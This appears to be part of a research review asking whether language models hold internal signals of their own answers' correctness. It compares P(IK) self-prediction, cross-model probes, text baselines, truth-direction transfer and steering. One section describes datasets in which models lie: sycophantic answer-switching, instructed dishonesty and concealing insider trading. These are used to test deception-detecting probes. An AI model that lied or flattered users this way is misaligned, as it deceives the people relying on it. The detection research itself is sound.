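| Difficulty and answer knowledge | Hide the answer from the estimator |
| Difficulty and wording | Compare several replies to the same question |
| Difficulty and internal state | Use questions that only one of two similar models gets right |
| Answer knowledge and wording | Show the bare answer without the rest of the reply |
| Answer knowledge and internal state | Let a more knowledgeable model judge the same answers |
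| Wording and internal state | Make the prediction before the model writes anything |

Any comparison between two predictors must also give both the same graded answers. Every model is better at some subjects than others, and an outside predictor can learn which ones from a record of past successes and failures, without access to the model's internals.

### Two models with different training data

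Kadavath and colleagues ran an early test of this kind with two 12-billion-parameter models that had the same architecture. Model A's pretraining data was four repetitions of a high-quality dataset. Model B's was one copy of that dataset mixed with a larger amount of lower-quality web text. They fine-tuned each model to predict P(IK) on trivia, then looked at the test questions that only one of the two models answered correctly:

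| Test questions | Mean score from A | Mean score from B |
|---|---|---|
| 650 that only A got right | 0.463 | 0.409 |
| 826 that only B got right | 0.408 | 0.477 |

Each model's P(IK) was about six points higher on questions only it got right than on questions only the other model got right. Shared difficulty can't explain this gap, because the two models score the two groups in opposite orders. But each estimator's training labels came from its own model's answers, so it could have produced the gap by learning which subjects that model is strong in, without reading the model's internal state.

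In a second experiment, Kadavath and colleagues therefore also trained each model on the other's labels. The AUROCs were:

| Starting model | Predicting A | Predicting B |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.863 | 0.846 |
| B | 0.863 | 0.872 |

Starting from the model being predicted helped for B but not for A. Kadavath and colleagues call these results mixed but encouraging.

One possible explanation is that B is the better starting point for any prediction, which would hide an advantage that A has in predicting itself. Averaging the two comparisons removes a general difference of this kind. If *a*<sub>XY</sub> is the AUROC when model X predicts model Y's correctness, the average advantage of self-prediction is

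$$s=\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(a_{AA}-a_{BA})+(a_{BB}-a_{AB})\right]$$

Here *s* is 0.013, assuming that B's general advantage is the same for both targets. Even then, the model's own state adds very little to an AUROC that is already about 0.86.

### Predicting another model's answers

Xiao and colleagues repeated the swap with two much larger models, Llama3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B. They fine-tuned each model to predict its own correctness on MMLU and the other's, with and without the response. The AUROCs were:

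| Predictor | Model being predicted | Question only | Question and response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Qwen | 0.763 | 0.838 |
| Llama | Qwen | 0.732 | 0.784 |
| Qwen | Llama | 0.753 | 0.875 |
| Llama | Llama | 0.747 | 0.788 |

Xiao and colleagues conclude that the models have little or no special information about their own correctness. Their main evidence in the question-only setting is accuracy, which was 83.1% when Qwen predicted its own correctness and 82.8% when Llama predicted Qwen's. But Qwen answers 83.5% of MMLU correctly, so a predictor that always expected success would do about as well. AUROC is more informative, and on that measure Qwen has an advantage of 0.031 in predicting its own correctness.

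Most of that advantage could come from Qwen being the better predictor overall. The average *s* is 0.013 without the response, the same as for the two 12-billion-parameter models. For a smaller pair, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B, it is 0.009. With about 3,500 test questions, each AUROC is uncertain by roughly 0.01, so neither result is convincing alone.

With the response included, *s* is about −0.02 and −0.01 for the two pairs. Qwen2.5-72B predicted Llama3-70B's correctness much better than Llama itself did. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to Qwen's greater knowledge of the right answers. A model may also be at a disadvantage in checking its own answers, because the false belief that led to a wrong answer can also make it look right. A different model is less likely to share that belief.

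A test without fine-tuning fits this explanation. Xiao and colleagues asked five models to judge their own and one another's answers. Qwen3-8B was the best judge of all five models' answers, including its own, with AUROCs of 0.79 to 0.84. Mistral 7B had an AUROC of 0.633 on its own answers, while the other four judges had 0.74 to 0.84 on them.

#### What each part of the response adds

Xiao and colleagues also removed parts of the input to find out where the predictive power came from. The table gives AUROCs for predicting Llama 3.1 8B's correctness on MMLU with models based on Qwen3-8B:

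| Input | Trained on Llama's answers | Trained on eight models' answers |
|---|---|---|
| Question | 0.735 | 0.781 |
| Question and answer letter | 0.810 | 0.852 |
| Question and full response | 0.857 | 0.890 |

For the predictor trained on eight models' answers, the question alone accounts for about 72% of the final margin above chance. Adding the answer letter accounts for another 18%, and adding the rest of the response accounts for the last 10%. Xiao and colleagues attribute this last gain to phrasing, such as "I believe the answer is 4" rather than "4". But the responses averaged about 200 tokens and often included reasoning, so the predictor could also have detected mistakes in the reasoning.

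The identity of the answering model mattered little. When Xiao and colleagues trained the answer-letter version without the model's name, AUROC fell only from 0.852 to 0.847. The correctness model also had an AUROC of 0.876 on Phi-3-mini, whose answers it had never trained on, compared with 0.853 for one trained on Phi-3-mini's own answers. Most of what these predictors learn must therefore apply to many models.

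Text that a model writes can still carry information specific to that model. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that a model's own explanations helped an observer predict its behaviour more than explanations from models in other families that had given the same answer. This result is about predicting behaviour rather than correctness, and any reader can use an explanation once it is written.

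### Text-only predictors

Cencerrado and colleagues trained assessors on text embeddings of trivia questions, and their results seem to support the opposite conclusion. For Llama 3.1 8B, the assessor scored higher than the activation direction learned from the same dataset on new trivia questions (0.852 against 0.804), but lower on Cities (0.663 against 0.732).

The table gives the direction's AUROC minus the assessor's. A positive number means that the activations did better.

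| Model | TriviaQA | Notable People | Cities | Medals | Arithmetic | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.05 | +0.09 | +0.07 | +0.06 | +0.33 | −0.02 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.07 | +0.13 | +0.21 | +0.20 | +0.39 | −0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | −0.05 | +0.08 | +0.13 | −0.04 | +0.44 | +0.02 |
| DeepSeek R1 Distill Qwen 32B | −0.06 | +0.12 | +0.22 | +0.04 | +0.51 | −0.02 |
| Mistral 7B | −0.05 | +0.09 | +0.17 | +0.01 | +0.29 | +0.02 |
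| Ministral 8B | −0.06 | +0.06 | +0.16 | +0.04 | +0.39 | −0.02 |

The assessor did better on trivia for five of the six models but worse almost everywhere else, apart from GSM8K, where neither method worked well. Cencerrado and colleagues conclude that the activations contain a transferable signal of the model's competence that the question's text lacks.

However, the comparison changes the classifier as well as the input. The direction is a difference of means, while the best assessor is a logistic regression, which is more likely to fit quirks of its training data. This could partly explain why the assessor does better on trivia and worse elsewhere. It would be fairer to compare the direction with a difference of means computed from the embeddings.

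The embedding is also a weak stand-in for an outside observer. Developers train embedding models to place similar texts close together, not to answer questions. An embedding may therefore contain little about how obscure Hungerford is, even though this is public knowledge that any good language model could learn. The results show that the activations contain information that transfers better than the embedding, but not that this information is specific to the model being judged.

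#### How much a tiny embedding can predict

In *Quantifying Genuine Awareness in Hallucination Prediction Beyond Question-Side Shortcuts*, Seo, Lee and Yeo (2025) used a text baseline, a classifier on sBERT embeddings, to estimate how much of a probe's performance comes from the model. sBERT has only 22.7 million parameters and presumably knows few facts, but the classifier still predicted whether Llama 3 8B answered correctly, with AUROCs of 0.67 to 0.83 on six datasets.

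Some cues the estimator could use have nothing to do with the model's knowledge. A question that offers two options is easier to guess than an open one. Answer keys can also be incomplete. If the key lists only physics as Daniel Bernoulli's field, for example, other correct answers count as wrong, and the estimator can learn which types of question have this problem.

Seo and colleagues subtract the text baseline's AUROC from the probe's and treat the difference as a measure of the model's awareness of its own knowledge. They also split some datasets so that the test questions come from new subject areas. ParaRel has short factual questions, and Explain requires longer answers.

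| Dataset and test questions | Text embedding | Activation probe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| ParaRel, same subjects | 0.826 | 0.888 | 0.062 |
| ParaRel, new subjects | 0.576 | 0.703 | 0.128 |
| Explain, same subjects | 0.694 | 0.847 | 0.153 |
| Explain, new subjects | 0.619 | 0.686 | 0.067 |

The probes lost a lot of accuracy on new subjects, which suggests that they relied partly on the same cues as the embeddings. On ParaRel, the difference between the two doubled. Seo and colleagues take increases like this as a sign that probes rely more on information about the model when shortcuts are removed.

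But AUROCs don't add up this way. Two independent, normally distributed signals that each have an AUROC of 0.70 give only 0.77 together, so subtracting one signal's AUROC from the combined figure would make the other look much weaker than it is. If the text signal on ParaRel combined this way with the part of the probe's signal that the text baseline misses, that part would have an AUROC of 0.78 on familiar subjects and 0.69 on new ones. It would be weaker on new subjects, not stronger.

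The subtraction also counts as self-knowledge everything that sBERT misses. sBERT is too small to encode which wrestlers or politicians are obscure, so this information remains in the difference even though it isn't private to Llama.

### Probes on another model's activations

A better control is another language model of similar ability, which can recognise an obscure person as well as the target can. Xiao and colleagues used such models but fine-tuned them, which doesn't test quite the same claim as a probe on fixed activations. Fine-tuning changes the activations, and about 10,000 graded answers let any capable model learn which questions the target gets wrong. If two fine-tuned models predict equally well, the target's private information adds little to a record of its past answers, but it could still be present in the original activations.

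In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) gave the same questions to Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B and trained logistic-regression probes on the activations at the end of each question. For example, they trained one probe on Qwen's activations and others on Llama's and Gemma's, all to predict whether Qwen answered correctly. They also tried an embedding model with 8 billion parameters.

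On the full test sets, Qwen's and Llama's own activations had no clear advantage over outside predictors. Gemma's had one on factual questions, but they were usually also the best outside predictor of the other two models, so they may simply contain better information about difficulty.

The models had the same result, right or wrong, on about 80% of questions in factual datasets and 75% in mathematics. A probe that detected whether Gemma could answer a question correctly would therefore usually be right about Qwen too. To remove this overlap, Ashuach and colleagues tested the same probes only on questions where the target and the other model had different results. The two P(IK) models' average scores on trivia also came from questions where the models' results differed.

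The table gives the AUROC of each model's own probe minus that of the best probe on another model, averaged over layers. It includes a larger model, Qwen 3 32B.

| Target model | Mintaka | TriviaQA | HotpotQA | MATH |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.023 | 0.034 | 0.025 | −0.010 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.032 | 0.018 | 0.020 | −0.011 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.016 | 0.015 | 0.015 | −0.004 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.000 | 0.022 | 0.015 | −0.009 |

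Mintaka, TriviaQA and HotpotQA all test factual recall here, because the models saw no supporting documents. On these datasets, nine of the twelve differences between probes on a model's own activations and outside probes were statistically significant. The differences reached 0.081 when each probe used its best layer. On MATH, a model's own activations had no advantage, even at the best layer. On GSM1K, a set of school-level word problems, the outside probes were often better, though some of these comparisons used fewer than 200 questions.

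Ashuach and colleagues conclude that models have privileged knowledge of whether their answers are correct on factual questions but not in mathematics. The factual advantage was near zero in early layers and became reliable about a quarter to two-fifths of the way through the model. This pattern would make sense if the advantage came from an attempt to recall the fact. The difficulty of a mathematics problem may depend more on its structure, which any model can detect.

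The advantage is real but very small in practice. Ashuach and colleagues also report each difference as a share of the gap between the best outside probe and a perfect score. These shares imply that Gemma's own probe had an AUROC of about 0.53 on the TriviaQA disagreements, compared with 0.50 for the best outside probe.

Part of the difference may also come from outside probes ranking answers backwards. On these questions, the target is wrong whenever the other model is right, so if a probe on Gemma's activations detects Gemma's private signal, it will tend to score Qwen's wrong answers above its right ones. That would still be evidence of private information, but in Gemma rather than in Qwen. The size of the difference therefore isn't a good measure of how much a model's own activations improve its estimator.

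Another experiment suggests how much of the signal is familiarity with names and topics. Ashuach and colleagues reduced each question to its nouns and named entities, in the form "This text discusses...", and trained probes on the resulting activations. The probes kept 54% to 75% of the original margin above chance on the factual datasets and 76% on MATH. On GSM1K they were no better than chance, because it is hard to judge the difficulty of a word problem from a phrase like "savings account".

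Each of these probes was tested on the same dataset it was trained on, so the results don't show whether the small part of the signal found only in a model's own activations transfers between tasks. A direct test would be to train one probe on Llama's activations and another on Qwen's, both to predict Qwen's correctness on trivia questions, and then compare them on Cities.

### Recall is not the same as being right

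Even an estimator that reads the model's state may be detecting something other than correctness. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* that activations mainly show whether the model is recalling something about the subject of the question. For example, a model that strongly associates Barack Obama with Chicago can use that association to say correctly that he studied there, or to say wrongly that he was born there.

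Cheang and colleagues separated such errors from guesses by blocking attention to the subject's name and measuring how much the output probabilities changed. They classed an error as associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers. Of Llama 3 8B's 8,787 errors, 1,406 were associated.

Detectors separated unassociated errors from correct answers with AUROCs of 0.86 to 0.93, but the range for associated errors was only 0.48 to 0.69. Part of this gap follows from the definition of associated errors, which selects errors that depend on the subject in the way correct answers do. But other interventions, on the activations at the subject's name and at the last token, also had similar effects on associated errors and correct answers.

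This could affect transfer, because the mix of errors depends on the questions. Only about 1% of Llama's errors were associated for the least popular subjects, measured by Wikipedia page views, compared with nearly 30% for the most popular. An estimator that detects recall could work well on several datasets of obscure facts and then miss many errors about famous people.

#### When the model misjudges its own answer

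An estimator that reads an answer's activations might also be picking up the model's own verdict on whether the answer is correct. Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, tested this with cases where the verdict was wrong. Lu sampled eight answers to each question, chose one right and one wrong, and asked the model whether each was correct. Lu kept only the questions on which the model gave confident verdicts for both answers.

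This gives four groups, since an answer can be right (R) or wrong (W), and the model can endorse (E) or reject (N) it. From the average activations of the groups, Lu computed one direction for the model's judgement and another for correctness:

$$w_{\text{judgement}}=\tfrac12\left[(\mu_{RE}-\mu_{RN})+(\mu_{WE}-\mu_{WN})\right]$$

$$w_{\text{correctness}}=\tfrac12\left[(\mu_{RE}-\mu_{WE})+(\mu_{RN}-\mu_{WN})\right]$$

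The activations come from the end of the answer, before the model is asked for its verdict. Lu learned the directions from mathematics problems and tested them on questions about film actors, then did the reverse. The test used only right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. An AUROC above 0.5 means a direction tended to rank these answers according to the label it was trained on.

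| Model | Judgement, maths to films | Correctness, maths to films | Judgement, films to maths | Correctness, films to maths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.750 | 0.300 | 0.670 | 0.368 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.823 | 0.222 | 0.572 | 0.434 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.708 | 0.286 | 0.781 | 0.215 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.928 | 0.167 | 0.776 | 0.441 |

The judgement direction transferred in every case, while the correctness direction tended to rank the answers backwards. An ordinary difference of means between right and wrong answers also followed the model's judgement. It ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones in all eight transfers, with AUROCs of 0.57 to 0.87, even though its training did not use the verdicts.

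Any estimator based on the model's judgement will score very badly on these cases, because Lu chose ones where that judgement is wrong. Judgement and correctness usually agree on ordinary answers, so the same direction could be quite useful there. But it would be least reliable on the model's confident mistakes, which are the errors a user most needs to catch.

The backwards ranking also doesn't prove that the activations lack a separate correctness signal. The model may endorse right answers more strongly than wrong ones, say with 95% confidence versus 80%. The correctness direction would then contain some of the model's confidence, which would push endorsed wrong answers above rejected right ones. Lu found the same pattern with different confidence thresholds, so this may not be the full explanation. The correctness direction also did badly within a single domain, ranking answers better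 than chance in only one of eight cases, so its failure isn't specific to transfer.

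## Does failed transfer show that there is no general signal?

Probes trained on one task often fail on another, and some researchers conclude from this that models have no general signal of correctness. They argue that if a single internal feature tracked correctness on every task, a probe trained on any one task would find it and work on the others. Orgad and colleagues reasoned roughly this way from poor transfer, and Azizian and colleagues did so from the angles between probes.

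It is doubtful that training on one task would find a general signal, if one exists, because training favours whatever best separates right from wrong answers in that task's data, whether or not it works on other tasks.

### A shared signal that a probe misses

Suppose, as an invented example, that activations for right and wrong answers differ by 1 along an axis that all tasks share, and by 3 along another axis that is specific to each task. Every axis also has random noise with a standard deviation of 1. With the shared axis listed first, then task A's and task B's, the difference-of-means directions are

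$$w_A=(1,3,0),\qquad w_B=(1,0,3)$$

Their cosine is 0.1, so they look nearly perpendicular. If *δ* is the difference between right and wrong answers on the test task, a direction *w* has

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{w^\top\delta}{\sqrt2\,\lVert w\rVert}\right)$$

| Direction | Task A | Task B | Unseen task C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on A | 0.99 | 0.59 | 0.59 |
| Trained on A and B together | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.62 |
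| Shared axis alone | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.76 |

The direction from task A is almost perfect on task A but not much better than guessing on task B. The shared axis still exists, and a probe that used only that axis would score 0.76 on every task.

Joint training helps less than the middle row suggests, because it does well on A and B mainly by including both of their specific axes, which are useless on task C. Training on six tasks would raise the score on a new task to 0.67, and training on 41 would raise it to 0.74. Even the shared axis alone would score far below the 0.99 of a probe trained on the target task. The leave-one-out failures that Azizian and colleagues found could therefore occur even if there is a shared signal.

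Failed transfer still gives some evidence about whether two tasks share a signal. Without the shared axis, the direction from task A would score exactly 0.50 on task B, so the 0.59 in this example is evidence of a modest shared signal. A score of 0.50 would be evidence against a shared signal, but only at the layer and token that the probe reads. In Llama 3.3 70B, for instance, Cencerrado and colleagues' trivia direction was at chance on GSM8K at one layer but not at another.

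Negated statements provide a real case. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* (2026) computes one direction from plain statements, *t*<sub>A</sub>, and one from negated statements, *t*<sub>N</sub>, each pointing from false to true. Half their sum, *g*, is the part they share, and half their difference, *p*, is the part that reverses under negation. Then

$$t_A=g+p,\qquad t_N=g-p,\qquad t_A^\top t_N=\lVert g\rVert^2-\lVert p\rVert^2$$

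If *p* is longer than *g*, a difference-of-means probe trained on plain statements will tend to rank negated ones backwards, even though the general direction *g* exists. Something similar seems to happen in the early layers of Llama 3.1 8B, where *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* found that probes trained on plain facts ranked negated ones backwards.

### Truth directions of different generality

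Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, make the same objection to the argument from failed transfer. They propose that a model has many truth directions, some of which work in every domain, some in several and some in only one. A probe trained on a single domain picks up a mixture of these. They tested this mainly on Llama 3.3 70B Instruct, using logistic-regression probes on activations averaged over the response's tokens.

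They used true and false statements of five types:

- Definitional statements are true by the meaning of words, such as that a triangle has three sides.
- Empirical statements are facts about the world, such as the boiling point of water.
- Logical statements follow by inference.
- Fictional statements are true within a story, such as that Peter Pan can fly.
- Ethical statements judge whether an action was wrong.

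They also built two datasets of lies. For sycophantic lying, they asked the model a science or mathematics question, then asked it again with a message from a supposed expert who preferred a different answer. If the model switched to the expert's answer, they counted the new answer as a lie. For expectation-inverted lying, they told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. They counted true statements as lies because these went against what the user had asked for. Their remaining tests came from earlier work on deliberate deception, such as concealing insider trading.

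Every probe had an AUROC above 0.95 on its own domain. Probes trained on one of the five truth types also transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitional statements had an AUROC of 0.99 on empirical statements. But probes trained on these types scored only about 0.55 on the two new lying datasets, and a probe trained on expectation-inverted lying scored about 0.28 on the truth types. A single probe trained on all the domains together did about as well on each domain as the best single-domain probe.

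The labels may explain part of the failure. A probe that detects plain truth should rank the expectation-inverted statements backwards, because the true ones are labeled as lies. The score of 0.28 in the other direction suggests that the probe detected something related to plain truth, with the sign reversed.

The sycophancy labels are debatable too. A model that changes its answer after hearing from a physics professor may be deferring to better evidence rather than lying. If so, a probe that detects what the model currently treats as true should not flag the new answer.

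#### What the all-domain probe shows

Ying and colleagues conclude from the all-domain probe that general truth directions exist. This is true in the sense that one direction works on every domain tested. But the training data included all of those domains, so the result doesn't show that the direction could be found without data from them. When sycophancy was missing from the training data, the probes mostly failed to detect it.

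The result also doesn't show that the domains share a feature, because a joint probe can succeed by adding up separate signals. Without the shared axis, joint training in the invented example still gives an AUROC of 0.93 on both training tasks and exactly 0.50 on the unseen one. The joint probe does just as well on the training tasks if the shared axis points in opposite directions for them, as plain truth does for the empirical and expectation-inverted statements. Ying and colleagues also suggest that their general directions might be sums of specific ones.

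The transfer among the five truth types is better evidence of a shared signal, because the probes had no training examples from the domain they were tested on. Gemini 3 Pro wrote both the true and the false statements for four of the types, so a probe might have learned how Gemini writes false claims. But probes also transferred to and from the ethical statements, which came from an older dataset and had a different format.

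#### Mahalanobis cosine similarity

Most pairs of probes had an ordinary cosine similarity near zero, including some that transferred almost perfectly. Ying and colleagues argue that these low values are a fault of the measure. Activations for their data vary along fewer than 200 of 8,192 dimensions, so most of a probe's weights have almost no effect on its scores but still count fully towards the cosine.

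Mahalanobis cosine similarity corrects for this by weighting each direction by how much the test data varies along it. With **Σ** as the covariance matrix of the activations on the test task, it is

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

For example, suppose activations have a variance of 100 along one axis and 0.01 along another, and two probes have weights (1, 3) and (1, −3). Their ordinary cosine is −0.8, which makes them look opposed, but their Mahalanobis cosine is 0.998 because the axis on which they disagree hardly affects their scores.

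Across pairs of datasets, the Mahalanobis cosine accounted for 98% of the variation in transferred AUROC (an *R*² of 0.98), compared with 56% for the ordinary cosine. In *Comparing Linear Probes with Mahalanobis Cosine Similarity*, Ying, Hase and Kriegeskorte (2026) found that the Mahalanobis cosine's *R*² stayed above 0.93 in two smaller models, at other layers, and for probes unrelated to truth, such as ones that classify text by gender, while the ordinary cosine's *R*² fell as low as 0.06.

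They also explain why the fit is so close. Let *s* be the gap between a probe's average scores for the two classes on the test task, divided by the spread within each class. With equal numbers of each class and normally distributed scores,

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{s}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad \cos_\Sigma\approx\frac{s}{\sqrt{4+s^2}}$$

The approximation holds if the probe trained on the target is close to the best possible linear probe and separates the classes very well. As *s* goes from 0 to 1 to 2, AUROC rises from 0.50 to 0.76 to 0.92 and the cosine rises from 0 to 0.45 to 0.71, so AUROC is nearly linear in the cosine over this range.

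The *R*² of 0.98 therefore follows largely from the mathematics rather than from anything specific to language models. The Mahalanobis cosine is another measure of how well a probe transfers, and doesn't explain why one transfers badly. Computing it also requires graded examples from the target task, which are enough to measure AUROC directly. The fit was weaker for difference-of-means probes, with an *R*² of 0.79.

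Here it mainly shows how little the ordinary cosine can establish. The low cosines that Azizian and colleagues found don't show that their tasks have separate signals, but the poor transfer they measured directly still needs an explanation.

#### Erasing directions

To find directions of different generality, Ying and colleagues removed information from the activations in stages. They trained a probe on all the domains, took its direction *v* (scaled to length 1), and removed that direction from every activation:

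$$h'=h-(h^\top v)\,v$$

They then trained a new probe on what was left and repeated the process. The first five directions, all perpendicular to one another, had high accuracy across the domains. The first direction's accuracy ranged from 0.85 on logical statements to 1.00 on insider trading.

They then also removed the directions shared by smaller groups of domains and trained probes on each domain separately. Most of these probes classified their own domain well but were near chance on the others. So even domains with excellent transfer between them contain signals that don't transfer.

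It is less clear whether these leftover signals concern truth. Gemini made statements false by adding "not", changing a number or swapping in wrong information, and each method could leave different traces in different domains. A direction that detects these traces would look just like a domain-specific truth direction. Ying and colleagues acknowledge that model-written data may contain misleading cues.

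They also used LEACE, a method that changes activations as little as possible while preventing any linear classifier from predicting a given label. For a true-or-false label, this means removing a single dimension. They erased one truth type at a time and retrained all the probes.

Probes for the other types remained almost perfect on their own domains, but many transferred less widely, still working on some domains and failing completely on others. This suggests that the original transfer depended partly on directions that only some of the domains share, and that each domain also contained other signals that a probe could use.

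To estimate how widely each signal is shared, they fitted a model in which a probe's AUROC above chance is the sum of contributions from the signals that its training and test domains share. The best fit gave most of the weight to signals shared by three to six domains, rather than by all or only one. The exact groupings are uncertain because contributions to AUROC aren't additive. But signals shared by some domains and not others would also fit the clusters of question-answering datasets that Orgad and colleagues and Azizian and colleagues found.

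#### Before and after post-training

How well a probe transfers between the same tasks can depend on how developers trained the model. Ying and colleagues compared chat models with their base models, the versions from before post-training. In the base versions of both Llama 70B and 8B, probes trained on four of the truth types had an AUROC of 0.74 on sycophantic lying. In the chat versions, the AUROC was 0.62 for 70B and 0.59 for 8B. The Qwen models showed a similar difference, but only when the researchers penalised large probe weights more heavily.

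They suggest this change may help explain why chat models are more sycophantic. That is speculative, since they didn't test whether moving the representations back would reduce sycophancy. The comparison does show that poor transfer between two tasks in a chat model isn't necessarily a fixed property of the tasks, because post-training may have separated signals that were closer together before.

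### Does successful transfer show a general signal?

Conversely, if a probe trained on trivia works on biology questions, it is easy to conclude that it detects correctness. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) reports that probes trained to detect made-up names and other entities in long answers also did well on mathematics problems. The paper takes this as a sign that the probes capture correctness more generally.

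A probe can transfer by detecting something that only correlates with correctness on both tasks. Suppose a model gets 80% of questions about famous subjects right and 30% of questions about obscure ones, and each dataset has equal numbers of both. A probe that detected only fame would have an AUROC of 0.75 on every such dataset. It would transfer perfectly, even though it couldn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones within either group.

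Fame is a realistic candidate. Cheang and colleagues tested how well the number of Wikipedia page views for a question's subject could separate correct answers from errors, without any access to the model. The table compares it with probes on Llama 3 8B, for errors that did and didn't rely on the model's associations with the subject:

| Score | AUROC, unassociated errors | AUROC, associated errors |
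|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |
| Three activation probes | 0.91–0.93 | 0.58–0.69 |

On associated errors, the probes did much worse than on unassociated ones but kept some accuracy, while page views were useless. The probes were therefore measuring more than fame. But page views did almost as well as the probes on unassociated errors, so fame, or something close to it, could account for most of the probes' success there.

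Models seem to represent how familiar a name is. *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options* (2026) finds an average rank correlation of 0.70 between page views and the probability that 22 models give to each name. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know?* (2026) reports that, in a family of Polish language models, probes separating known names from invented ones transfer between types of entity. It suggests that signals of familiarity transfer better than signals of truthfulness.

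"Familiarity" may, however, be a mixture of signals. In *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models* (2026), a simple classifier using only a name's spelling separated real from made-up names with an AUROC of 0.786, compared with 0.859 to 0.934 for probes.

Fame can't explain why trivia directions ranked simple sums well, because sums have no famous subjects. A broader kind of familiarity might explain it, since small numbers and short sums appear in text more often than larger numbers and longer sums.

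Another candidate is the model's own judgement of its answer. Lu found that a direction for this judgement transferred between mathematics and film questions, even on cases chosen because the judgement was wrong. The same direction also transferred to MMLU and TruthfulQA, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.82, while the correctness direction scored below 0.5 in all 16 tests. After adjustment for the answer option's probability and token count, the judgement direction still scored higher than the correctness direction in 15 of the 16 tests.

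A judgement signal that worked on every task would be general in an important sense, and many people would describe it as the model knowing what it knows. But it would still miss every mistake that the model confidently judges to be correct. Distinguishing it from a correctness signal requires testing cases where the two disagree, as Lu did, rather than adding datasets where they usually agree.

### Directions that predict but do not steer

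Even a direction that predicts correctness everywhere might be something that researchers can extract but the model never uses. Whether such a direction counts as the model's knowledge depends partly on what "knowledge" means. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, propose four requirements for an internal representation to count as belief-like, each of which it can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

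- Accuracy: it is mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs.
- Coherence: it gives consistent results for negations, combinations and rewordings of a statement.
- Uniformity: the same method of reading it works in every domain. A direction that flips from one subject to another would not qualify.
- Use: the model uses it in deciding what to output.

Ying and colleagues' general direction does well on accuracy and uniformity but poorly on use. They added truth directions to the activations of Llama 3.1 8B and measured how much more probable the right answer became relative to a wrong one on SimpleQA:

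$$\text{difference}=\log P(\text{right answer})-\log P(\text{wrong answer})$$

The domain-specific directions increased this difference by 0.05 on average, while the general direction reduced it by 0.07. Both effects are tiny, since a change of 0.05 raises the odds of the right answer over the wrong one by about 5%, which would rarely change the model's answer.

The general direction may also have failed because its training data included sycophancy. The direction specific to sycophancy did even more harm on these factual questions.

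Other attempts at steering have had mixed results. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) reports that Yuan and colleagues steered two models along a correctness probe's direction without consistently raising accuracy. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) tested seven ways of choosing a direction in models that pass their activations through the same layers repeatedly. In these small tests, steering changed the outputs, but not in the intended way. Cho and colleagues did improve accuracy on TruthfulQA, using a direction learned from that dataset.

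Accuracy seems the wrong thing to measure, though, if the direction represents confidence. Raising a person's confidence doesn't give them the right answer, and it probably doesn't give a language model the right answer either. A confidence signal that the model uses should affect how the model treats its answer, for example whether it hedges, checks the answer or takes it back.

In *When Do LLMs Admit Their Mistakes?*, Yang and Jia (2025) computed a direction from right and wrong answers to trivia and science questions. They then used it to steer models as they continued writing after giving an answer, such as the name of a politician born in New York City. Steering towards "incorrect" made three models take back their answers more than 70% of the time, while steering towards "correct" reduced this almost to zero. The data used to compute the direction included no examples of taking back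 an answer, so this is good evidence that the models use the direction, or something close to it.

The effect also extended to arithmetic. When Yang and Jia pushed Llama 3.1 8B towards "incorrect" at the point where it had made a mistake on a GSM8K problem, it then reached the right answer in 20% of cases. They had to know where the mistake was, so this isn't a practical way to correct errors. But it suggests that a direction learned from factual questions has some role in mathematics too.

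A model can also contain information that does not affect its output. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) studies a task where a model must pick the right value from about 50 candidates. In one condition, when the model gave a wrong value, a probe on the last layer recovered the right one 74% of the time. By Herrmann and Levinstein's standards, such information would not count as a belief, because the model did not use it. For detecting errors, the model does not need to use the information, as long as the probe keeps working on new tasks.

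### From true statements to a model's own answers

Much of the best evidence for shared directions comes from statements the model did not write, so it may not apply to confidence in the model's own answers. A model may treat its own wrong answer as true, and a probe that perfectly detected what the model treats as true would then give that answer a high score.

The deception benchmarks that Ying and colleagues used contain the model's own responses, but they don't fill this gap because deception differs from an honest mistake. In those tests, the model has a reason to produce a false statement and presumably has the true information.

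Truth, common opinion and the model's own belief nearly always agree on the well-established statements used for training. Bao and colleagues accept that their probes probably capture the overlap between widely held human beliefs and truth. That overlap is much less useful for hard questions, where the model's belief is often wrong.

Yang and Jia collected wrong answers that the models contradicted when asked about the same facts separately. For example, a model might name Hillary Clinton as a politician born in New York City but give her real birthplace when asked for it. Probes trained on supplied answers were poor at telling these mistakes from correct answers, but much better at predicting whether the model would take its answer back. The models took back at most about a quarter of the mistakes.

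Yang and Jia conclude that the probes detect what the model believes at that moment, even when this conflicts with knowledge it can produce in another context. If they are right, a general truth direction can also be a poor confidence estimator. It would work on many kinds of supplied statements because the model's beliefs about them are true, but fail on the model's own mistakes because the model believes them.

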